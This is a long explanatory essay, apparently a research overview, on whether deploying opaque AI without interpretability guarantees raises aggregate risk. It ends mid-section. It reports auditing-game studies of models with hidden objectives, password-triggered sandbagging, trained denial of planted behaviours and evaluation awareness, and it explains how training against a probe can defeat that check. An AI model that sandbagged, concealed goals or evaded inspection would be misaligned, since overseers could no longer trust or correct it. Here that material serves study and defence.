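# Does deploying AI systems without interpretability guarantees raise overall risk?

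## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system produces its outputs, from its structure or its internal computations. The large language models behind today's chatbots have little of it. Their developers can read every number inside a model and record everything it does, but they cannot in general predict from the numbers what it will do in a situation nobody has tested. Companies sell these systems anyway, and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, describes a growing desire to use them for high-stakes work, from military intelligence to key sectors of the economy. The question is whether deploying them without any assurance based on their internal workings raises the total risk to people and society, and under what conditions it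 does not.

### Why a trained neural network is opaque

An ordinary program does what it does because somebody wrote instructions for it. A food delivery app lets the customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for that, and another programmer can find that code.

A neural network is made differently. Its designers choose a general layout, a body of data and a training procedure. The network starts as a mass of more or less random numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each simple unit (a "neuron") influences the others. The training procedure feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the wanted one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these shifts, the network can translate a letter or summarise a financial report, though nobody wrote a rule for translating. Whatever rules the network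 follows are spread across billions of weights, which the procedure selected because they gave good answers, regardless of whether a person could read them. The designers set the conditions for training but don't choose the individual weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei borrows a phrase from Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and describes such systems as grown more than built.

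Full access to a model's weights is therefore not enough to understand it. When Anthropic's researchers first looked inside small language models, they found that a few neurons each responded to one recognisable thing, while the vast majority responded to a mix of different things. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having each neuron help represent many of them. They later used a tool that looks for combinations of neurons to find over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized commercial model, which Amodei thinks is a small fraction of the total.

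Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed part of this account in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons have one main job and looked jumbled only because the tools were poor. The best comparison uses a single older model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of its neurons in 2023 and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His preliminary figure for a newer model is around 90%, though the blogger Zvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. If Cammarata is right, networks are much less opaque than the field believed, but knowing what individual neurons do is still not enough to know what a whole network will do. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind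 gave Hindustan Times a deliberately silly example: a neuron that recognises pointed objects could, when it fires together with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes from the scholar Jenna Burrell three reasons why people cannot see into a system: scale and complexity, the technical illiteracy of the person looking, and corporate or state secrecy. Training can overcome the second and a court order the third. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly separates systems that are opaque in practice, to users who lack the skill to question them, from systems that are opaque in principle, to users and developers alike. Time also matters when deciding whether to deploy a system. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), the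 philosopher Eric Schliesser calls a process opaque when the decision-maker cannot survey its steps, from input to output, in a timely manner. By that definition, a network that a research team could decipher in two years is opaque to a hospital that must choose a supplier next month.

### An interpretable model, an explanation and a disclosure

A buyer who asks whether a system is "transparent" may hear yes for any of three quite different reasons.

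The seller may mean that the model itself is interpretable. For example, a bank might use a card that gives loan applicants points for a steady job and for years at one address, and lend to everyone above a certain total. An applicant can read the rule that decides her case and add up her points by hand. The definition allows for neural networks too. Bryon Aragam, a researcher quoted by Chicago Booth, says designers can build interpretability into even the biggest and deepest network from the beginning.

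The seller may instead mean an explanation produced after the fact. The bank keeps its opaque network and adds a second, simpler program, which reports that low income was the main reason for a refusal. The applicant then reads an approximation of the network's rule. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI governance, argues that such approximations lose accuracy because they leave out interactions among many factors. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) concludes that an explanatory model can never match the original perfectly. An imperfect explanation may still expose a crude error, such as a network that relies on postcodes, but it is a weak basis for a promise about cases that nobody has examined. A similar limit applies to the "chain of thought", the working that some language models write out before they answer. Fortune (2025) noted that there is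 often evidence that this text does not match the steps the model takes.

Finally, the seller may mean disclosure of what data went into the system, which tests it passed and who approved its release. Disclosure lets outsiders check whether a company did what it promised, and Amodei wants governments to require it of AI companies. But even if a bank published its data, its code and all its weights, there might still be nobody who could tell an applicant why the network turned her down.

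### Guarantees, risks and uses

An *interpretability guarantee* is a justified assurance, based on a system's internal workings, that it will not behave in some specified harmful way. Suppose a cash machine's program checks every withdrawal and refuses any above a daily limit. An engineer who reads the program can promise that no sequence of key presses will get around the limit, including sequences no one has ever typed. Her promise doesn't cover other behaviour, such as whether the machine charges the right fee. From here on, an *opaque system* means one for which no such guarantee is available.

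To define the remaining terms, suppose a chatbot answers questions about whether two medicines are safe together, and one answer in a million sends somebody to hospital (the figures are invented). The *risk per use* is the expected harm from one use, here a millionth of a hospital stay. Most people would readily accept that. The *aggregate risk* is the total from all uses of all systems, including the effects that uses have on one another. At ten million questions a day, this chatbot alone contributes ten hospital stays a day to the total, not counting those effects. Some of those people might have come to the same harm by asking a neighbour instead, so the total alone does not show whether the chatbot has made things worse.

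*Restricted use* means deployment with limits on tasks, users, permissions, scale or duration. A restricted chatbot might serve only the pharmacists of one hospital, for six months, with a pharmacist approving each answer. *Unrestricted use* means deployment open to any user for any purpose, without enforced limits on what the system may do. Chatbots that companies run on their own servers usually have filters and rules, so they don't fully fit this definition. A model that anyone can download and run comes much closer, because whoever runs it can remove the safeguards.

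### What Amodei claimed

The best-known statement of the worry is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which itself sells opaque systems. Amodei expected that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Such systems would be central to the economy, technology and national security, and would act with great autonomy. He wrote that it was "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". His claim concerns very powerful systems and total ignorance, though people sometimes cite it as a condemnation of every AI system that nobody can read. He added that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, since each advance helps people find some problems, and he thought it too early for a law requiring companies to inspect their models.

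He argues that training might give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and that developers who cannot see its mechanisms cannot reliably predict or rule that out. Talking to the model is a poor test because a deceptive model would also deceive the tester; he compares it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent. Developers try to stop their models from helping with biological or cyber weapons, but they discover a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round the safeguards, only when someone stumbles on it, whereas inspecting the model might let them block whole classes of jailbreaks at once. His last reason is that opacity prevents some benefits, because firms keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work when they cannot put bounds on its errors. Unlike the other harms, this loss comes from systems that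 nobody deploys.

Amodei gave two dates for when reliable inspection might arrive. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. Anthropic's own, more modest goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the five-to-ten-year estimate to "AI companies", but it cites only Amodei's essay, so the estimate is one informed person's bet. Amodei also has commercial interests on both sides, because Anthropic earns its money from models it cannot fully interpret and hopes, by his own account, to turn interpretability into a competitive advantage.

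In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reports that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models, include interpretability evidence. But the 2027 goal calls for being able to rely on these methods, which is harder than using them in every assessment. Amodei has grown more worried about the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, partly to give interpretability more time, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names how well developers can look inside a model as one of three things that decide whether people lose control of it. The others are how carefully the developers train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

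One counterargument is that people already rely on many things they do not understand. Amodei calls the present ignorance of how AI works essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, but Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* cites the steam engine, which people knew worked long before they knew how. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School, points out that people have always coordinated by making themselves understood in conversation, without seeing inside each other's brains, and suggests that opacity may matter less if AI systems can do something similar. An essay in The Transmitter predicts that the public will be content with useful predictions that come without understanding. Not deploying AI can also do harm. A patient can die because an accurate but opaque scan-reader was not used, just as a patient can die because it made a wrong diagnosis.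 Amodei grants that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and the Federation of American Scientists foresees governments having to choose between deploying powerful opaque systems and falling behind.

### Three questions in one

Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Suppose two systems give the same output for every input, but only one is interpretable. They approve the same loans and make the same mistakes, so if opacity makes the other system worse, it must do so through something other than its outputs.

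Opacity can itself cause harm when someone is owed a reason. Amodei mentions mortgage lending, where the law requires explainable decisions. An applicant who cannot learn why the bank refused her cannot contest the decision or fix her finances, and she has that grievance even if the refusal was correct. Nobody is owed a comparable explanation of how a program sorts holiday photographs.

The more serious worry is that opacity hides harm. A *hidden fault* is a harmful tendency that testing has not revealed and that could affect many uses at once. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the example of a clockwork watch that ticks normally but will break next month. Someone would have to open the case to see the weak part. Testing is enough for the photograph sorter, since its errors appear on the screen. It may not be enough for a model that can tell when it is being tested, as Anthropic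 found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes could. If a model has no dangerous tendency, opacity also prevents its developers from confirming that by looking inside. How much this matters depends on how good the other evidence is.

The answer can depend on how widely a system is deployed. A hospital can be right to accept a system even if a whole country would be wrong to depend on it. A doctor with a mistaken belief about two medicines misleads her own patients, but the same mistake in a chatbot's weights is present in every copy at once. Other companies' products may have similar problems because, as Amodei observes, AI companies broadly share their training techniques, and those techniques could fail in a correlated way.

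Someone who must decide on a deployment has to take these matters in order. A person who begins by drawing up restrictions does not yet know which harm they should prevent, and one who totals the risk before choosing a comparison has a number but cannot tell whether risk has gone up. The order is this:

1. What does the lack of an interpretability guarantee show about the system, and has anyone inspected it and found signs of a problem?
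2. Would a more interpretable system do the job, and would it be safer in use?
3. What evidence of safety can people gather without seeing inside?
4. What would happen without the deployment? The difference between the two is the *marginal risk*.
5. What does the risk come to over all uses, if a single fault can strike many of them together?
6. Which limits on tasks, users, permissions, scale or duration would keep the total from rising?
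7. What would have to be true before anyone could safely lift those limits?

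## What a missing guarantee or a failed interpretability check shows

European law, American bank supervisors and AI developers have each set standards that touch on how well people can understand a system. None of these standards requires an interpretability guarantee, so a system can meet them all and still be opaque.

### What the current standards require

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device, to make them transparent. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires a design "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The maker must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, what could reduce that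 accuracy, foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, and how people should oversee the system. The instructions need to cover the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable".

This is mostly a duty to inform. The maker of an opaque scan-reader could probably comply, provided the radiologist knew what its scores meant and for which patients they were often wrong. The maker would not have to use the system's inner workings to show that the system lacked some harmful tendency. No court has tested that reading, because the duty has not yet taken effect. An annotated copy of *Article 13* gives the start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

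In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how a bank should validate a statistical model before relying on it. This includes checking the model's "conceptual soundness", which normally means examining the theory behind it. Where that is impractical, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models, so a bank can choose the comparison without examining how its model works. They concede that "material model risk can remain" even after rigorous validation. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and it excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and AI agents (systems that take actions on their own).

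One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, the OCC promised a request for information about banks' use of the excluded systems. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) followed on 4 November with a framework to help its examiners judge them. ("Super intelligence" is here little more than the new official name for AI.) The framework adds no new requirements. In it, the OCC (2026) advises examiners to look at what would happen if a system failed, not at how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-following program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. A law firm summary, Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), lists six factors that examiners may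 consider, including the ability to explain or trace outputs and whether a decision can be reversed.

A developer's inspection of its own model comes closest to testing what matters, because it looks for harmful tendencies in the model's workings. Amodei describes the aim as a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He expects such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models before deployment. But a scan that is likely to find problems still can't guarantee that there are none, and the developer decides what to scan for and what to do about the result. The interpretability evidence in Anthropic's recent system cards shows that the company inspects its models, but a reader still has to find out how much those inspections can detect.

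### How researchers look inside a model

Current interpretability methods mostly work on *activations*, the numbers that represent how strongly each neuron fires when a model reads a prompt. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one prompt to the next.

A probe is a simple formula meant to read one fact from a model's list of activations, a₁, a₂, a₃ … To build a probe for deception, researchers collect many honest and many dishonest answers from a model and record the activations for each. A computer then finds multipliers w₁, w₂, w₃ … that make the score w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … high for the dishonest answers and low for the honest ones. The researchers compute this score for new answers and flag any that pass a threshold. A good probe shows that the activations contain something that accompanied deception in the examples, but it may not be deception itself. In *Auditing Games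 for Sandbagging* (2025), an experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues found that a habit of using double negatives could set off deception probes in harmless models.

A probe also finds only what its builders thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder has no such restriction. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

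activations ≈ f₁ × (pattern 1) + f₂ × (pattern 2) + …

On any one prompt, nearly all the strengths f₁, f₂ … are zero. The patterns are the combinations of neurons, or "features", in which Anthropic found its 30 million concepts. Researchers infer what a feature means from the texts that activate it, and Amodei reports that they use another AI system to do this at scale. One of his examples is a feature for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". The method can lead researchers to suspect a problem they hadn't thought of. It is much less useful for showing that a model has no problems, partly because the sum only approximates the activations and researchers don't examine what it leaves out. The dictionary of features is also incomplete. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

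Knowing which concepts are active doesn't reveal what the model does with them, so researchers also trace circuits, which are chains of features that activate one another. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei describes a model that is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It first activates a feature for Texas, and then "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". This circuit can show how the model reached that answer, but not how it would handle a request to hide a mistake from its employer. When Amodei wrote the essay, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

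Steering tests whether a feature or pattern causes anything by strengthening or weakening it and observing what changes. Anthropic once strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. If weakening the Texas feature makes the model stop answering "Austin", that is good evidence that the circuit is real. But a steered model is not quite the model the company plans to sell. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty to get them to admit hidden faults, but the models often confessed to faults they did not have.

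All of these methods are also limited because they examine the model only on prompts that somebody chose to run. Sheshadri and colleagues used activations from 50 general-purpose prompts for most of their internal tools. A fault that appears only when a user mentions a particular company may leave no trace in those activations.

### Why proofs do not fill the gap

A mathematical proof would not have this gap, because it covers every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. The bank's points card from the previous section allows a short proof. If a higher income never lowers an applicant's points, it can never turn an approval into a refusal.

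The same proof is much harder for a neural network. In a simple example, two neurons both receive the same number x, between −1 and 1. Each passes on x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network's output is one neuron's value minus the other's. The two values are always equal, so the output is always 0. A quick method of proof calculates each neuron's range separately. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so the method proves only that the output lies between −1 and 1. This is true but useless, because the method doesn't account for the two values being equal. In a deep network, the proven range widens in this way from layer to layer until it includes almost any output.

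An exact method tracks which neurons are on and which are off. Two neurons have four possible combinations, and three hundred have 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good software rules out huge groups of combinations at once, so people can prove useful things about larger networks than this number suggests. But language models have at least hundreds of thousands of neurons, which interact in more complicated ways than these on-off neurons do.

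A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, and faster computers would not remove that obstacle. "A higher income never lowers the score" is exact, but nobody has a formula for "the model never deceives its user", because whether a sentence deceives depends on what the user believes and on what is true. Proofs therefore suit small networks, or narrow properties such as "a small change to this image will not change the label". A buyer of a specialised component may be able to get a proof, but someone choosing a general-purpose chatbot can't expect proof that it has no harmful tendencies.

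### Can inspectors find a fault that somebody planted?

The best available test of inspection is an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a fault, and others try to find it without knowing what it is.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known errors in the program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams given the model found the hidden objective, and Amodei adds that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and the team without the data failed. A hospital that buys a model through the internet has even less access than that team, since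 it usually cannot see the model's activations either.

Taylor and colleagues made the game harder by including harmless models. They were studying sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the inspectors. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two out of five right, while random guessing would average 2.5.

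Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full ability. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (counting an easier practice round) and one blue team are too few for any statistical guarantee. Their red team was also trying to fool the blue team, and a fault that arises by accident might be easier to find.

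AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of human inspectors, which allows many more tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained every version to deny its behaviour when asked. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a model, used whatever extra tool the researchers had given it, and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

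| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written in bulk by a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Imagined user messages produced by the model, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's replies, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected earlier by an automatic auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
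| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that examine the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with plain chat, partly because it failed to use the evidence they produced. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

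Looking inside the model sometimes helped. Plain chat exposed a model's hidden hostility to AI regulation in one run out of 16, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight. Two of the tools that don't look inside the model exposed it in 15. On this evidence, someone with a limited budget for inspection should spend it first on asking better questions.

The comparison may understate how useful interpretability tools are. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to get more from the same tools. But they planted each behaviour with a short period of extra training, which tends to leave clear traces inside a model. A fault that developed slowly during ordinary training might be harder to detect.

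### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubt

Amodei and Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher, agree that today's interpretability tools are unreliable, but they disagree about where the research is heading. Amodei would bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" by 2035 at the latest. This hope rests on the idea that a model could fake its words much more easily than the computations that produce them. Nanda once believed this too, but writing in a personal capacity, he now argues that it holds behavioral tests and interpretability to different standards. He says people who make the argument correctly point out that a model can behave well because it knows it is being watched, but overlook problems with interpretability, such as superposition and errors in the tools, that would prevent confident conclusions even if no model ever tried to hide anything. He also doubts more generally that anyone can be very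 sure of a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by "reliable". Amodei wants a high probability of catching a wide range of problems. Nanda means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe from a system far more intelligent than people. A scan that caught 90% of faults would meet Amodei's standard but not Nanda's. Nanda also qualifies his pessimism, since he doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover about interpretability.

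He still wants the research to continue. A second method is valuable if it makes different mistakes from the first, and inspectors who combine several imperfect methods make deception harder and riskier for a model. AuditBench offers some support for this, even among tools that don't examine a model's internals. The agent recognised a model that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's conversations, against 17 with plain chat. But it recognised a model with a strong concern for animals in only 37 runs with Petri, against 60 with plain chat. An inspector who used both tools would miss less than one who used either alone.

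It is less certain than Nanda suggests that looking inside a model adds an *independent* signal. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, the innocent models' odd habits made their written answers look suspicious and also set off the probes. When both methods raise the same false alarm, using them together adds little to using one. The auditing results so far support Nanda's modest case for interpretability more than Amodei's hope for it, though we can't tell from them what the tools will be like in 2035.

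### What a result should do to a buyer's confidence

Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and that a check detects 60% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate how well a real check would perform. The 60% is close to the best result in AuditBench, where the agent had ten guesses. AuditBench gives no false-alarm rate because every model in it had a planted fault, but in the sandbagging game the blue team wrongly flagged every innocent model it saw.

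Out of 1,000 models, the check would give these results:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the check | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Passes the check | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a model hasn't been checked, its buyer knows only that 100 in 1,000 models are faulty, so the chance that this one is faulty is 10%. If the model passes the check, it is one of the 895 that pass, of which 40 are faulty, and the chance falls to about 4.5%. If it fails, it is one of the 105 that fail, of which 60 are faulty, and the chance rises to about 57%.

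The clean result is useful, but it only halves the risk. A second check with the same error rates but independent errors would catch 24 of the 40 faulty models that the first check missed, lowering the chance that a model passing both is faulty to about 1.9%. If the second check missed exactly the same models and raised the same false alarms, the chance would stay at 4.5%.

The share of models that are faulty to begin with matters as much as the quality of the check. If only one model in a hundred were faulty, a model that failed the check would have about an 11% chance of being faulty, so most alarms would be false. Nobody knows this share for any serious fault in today's models, so a real buyer should repeat the calculation with several estimates.

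A missing guarantee is no evidence against this model in particular, because almost every large language model lacks one, so the buyer's estimate of the chance of a hidden fault stays at 10%. A buyer who rejected a model for that reason alone would have to reject nearly all of them, including the ones that would have done a lot of good. It is more sensible to look for other evidence and ask how much harm a fault could do in the intended use. A 10% chance of a hidden fault is tolerable in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but even 4.5% is too high in a system that controls a power station.

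A failed check is evidence about this model, and here it makes a fault more likely than not. The buyer should stop and find out whether the model is one of the 60 with a fault or one of the 45 without. This requires asking exactly what the check found and running a different kind of check that the same harmless quirk would not set off. If the model failed a deception probe, for example, an inspector could see whether the probe also reacts to honest answers that contain double negatives. Good results on ordinary tests are not enough to dismiss the failed check, since a hidden fault would not show up in them.

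### Training a model until it passes

A developer whose model fails the check may be tempted to train it further until it passes. Suppose the developers of all 105 failed models do this, so that all 1,000 models now pass. If the training fixed all 60 faulty models among the 105, only the 40 that the check missed are still faulty, and the chance of a fault is 4%. If it fixed half of the 60, the chance is 7%. If it only taught them to pass the check, 100 models are still faulty and the chance is 10%, the same as with no check. The buyer sees a pass in all three cases and can't tell from the result which chance applies.

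Training a model to pass an interpretability check can make the check unreliable, because training rewards a passing score however the model reaches it. Suppose a developer trains a model to lower its score on a deception probe. The model may become less deceptive, or the activations that go with deception may shift into a pattern that the probe doesn't measure. Both changes lower the score, so the developer can't tell from the score which one happened, even if the probe could have detected deception before the training.

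AuditBench shows that a model can learn to pass a check while keeping the behaviour the check is meant to detect. The check was the simplest one, asking the model. At first, many of the models readily confessed to their planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained them on altered conversations from which the confessions had been removed. The models confessed far less often, but all of them still showed their planted behaviours more than the original Llama did. The researchers deliberately kept examples of the bad behaviour in the training data, which an honest developer wouldn't do, so the experiment doesn't show how often training accidentally removes the confessions but leaves the behaviour.

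This is a difficulty for Amodei's medical comparison, in which a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether it is working. The second scan is informative because the drug can change the image only by changing the disease. A developer can stay close to this by using the scan to find the cause of a fault, such as a batch of bad training examples, and then removing that cause without rewarding the model for a better scan. It also helps to keep at least one check out of both training and the choice between versions of the model. Even then, repeated attempts weaken the evidence, because a developer who tries twenty versions and releases the one that passes may have found the one whose fault the check misses. A buyer who is told that a model passed should therefore ask how many times it failed first and what the developer changed in between.

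## Whether a more interpretable system would be safer in use

A buyer who can't rely on inspections of an opaque system may be able to buy an interpretable one instead. Whether that is safer depends on how much accuracy the buyer gives up and on what people do when they can see how the system reaches its outputs.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks buyers often don't have to give up any accuracy to get an interpretable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her claim is strongest for tabular data, where each column is something people already understand, such as age or number of late payments. She says simple models often do about as well as neural networks on such data.

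Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about a person, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with three rules derived by computer from data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else they predict no arrest. Rudin reports that the rules and COMPAS have similar rates of false positives and similar rates of false negatives.

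The computer found the rules by looking for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, which is one reason many organisations never try.

COMPAS is a weak test of the claim, though, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin herself thinks people could interpret it if the company published it. A credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO is a better test. It supplied 23 facts about each of roughly 10,000 loan applicants. In her talk slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin reports that her team's interpretable entry was right 73.8% of the time, against 73% for the best opaque model. IBM's entry,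 which used only six questions, was right 71.8% of the time. So interpretability did not reduce accuracy here, but extreme simplicity reduced it slightly.

Rudin suspects that simple models often match the accuracy of complicated ones because limited data let many different models predict about equally well. If there are enough good models, at least one is probably simple. She presents this as a theory, and it is most plausible where the data leave a lot of uncertainty. For example, nobody can tell from a short criminal record exactly who will be arrested, so a complicated model can improve little on a simple one.

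A readable model also makes other mistakes easier to find. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a 137-question COMPAS form, about 75% of forms will contain an error. Rudin cites a man who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score. Some judges may also not know that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. With the three rules, a judge can see what is missing, and a defendant can object that the first rule treats young men differently from young women.

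Adding an explanation to an opaque model doesn't give people the same protection as using an interpretable one. ProPublica, a news organisation, built a simple model that used race to approximate COMPAS's scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks the accusation may have been mistaken. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a stand-in model can use race to reproduce many of the scores even if COMPAS never uses it.

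### Why the argument does not carry over simply to language models

A language model receives a string of words whose meaning depends on the words around them, not a table with a column for each relevant fact, such as whether a customer is being sarcastic. Its output is also much more varied than a yes or no. Rudin's theory gives little help here because it applies only when some simple model is nearly as good as the best one, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can draft a contract or explain a diagnosis.

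Image recognition is an intermediate case. Rudin describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the similarities to choose a species, and is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. A birdwatcher can see which parts the network matched and disagree with a match. But the similarity scores still come from a neural network, and someone first had to decide what counts as a good reason for identifying a bird. A general-purpose chatbot does thousands of different jobs, and what counts as a good reason is different in each.

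Rudin's argument does apply when people use a language model for a job that a table could handle. A bank might paste loan applications into a chatbot and ask it whom to refuse. Before relying on the chatbot, the bank should find out how well a points card does on the same applications. Rudin suggests a rule that would force this comparison by banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performed equally well. Her milder proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. She concedes that the strict rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies away from useful work.

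### Does seeing the reason help people catch errors?

The choice is easy when a more interpretable system is as accurate as a less interpretable one. But people often also want interpretability because they expect someone to notice when the system's reason is bad and correct the output. This reduces harm only if that person also leaves correct outputs alone.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two facts about the apartment for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in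 behaviour came from the way the model was presented.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula understood the model and were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque eight-fact model, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the predictions unchanged.

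The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003; chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand). The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

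In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting the price. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The formula made people worse at correcting the price only when there was no warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people focused on the numbers in the formula and overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

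The participants were members of the public paid at most $2.50, and doctors or loan officers might read a formula more carefully. The formula clearly helped the researchers, who could see that it overvalued bathrooms and used this to invent an apartment that it would misprice. An engineer testing a model before release could do the same, so interpretability may be more useful to people with time to look for faults than to those making quick decisions.

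The danger was larger when professionals received bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each a cause. Each clinician was assigned two cases to diagnose without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased model. About half also saw image-based explanations of the models' predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

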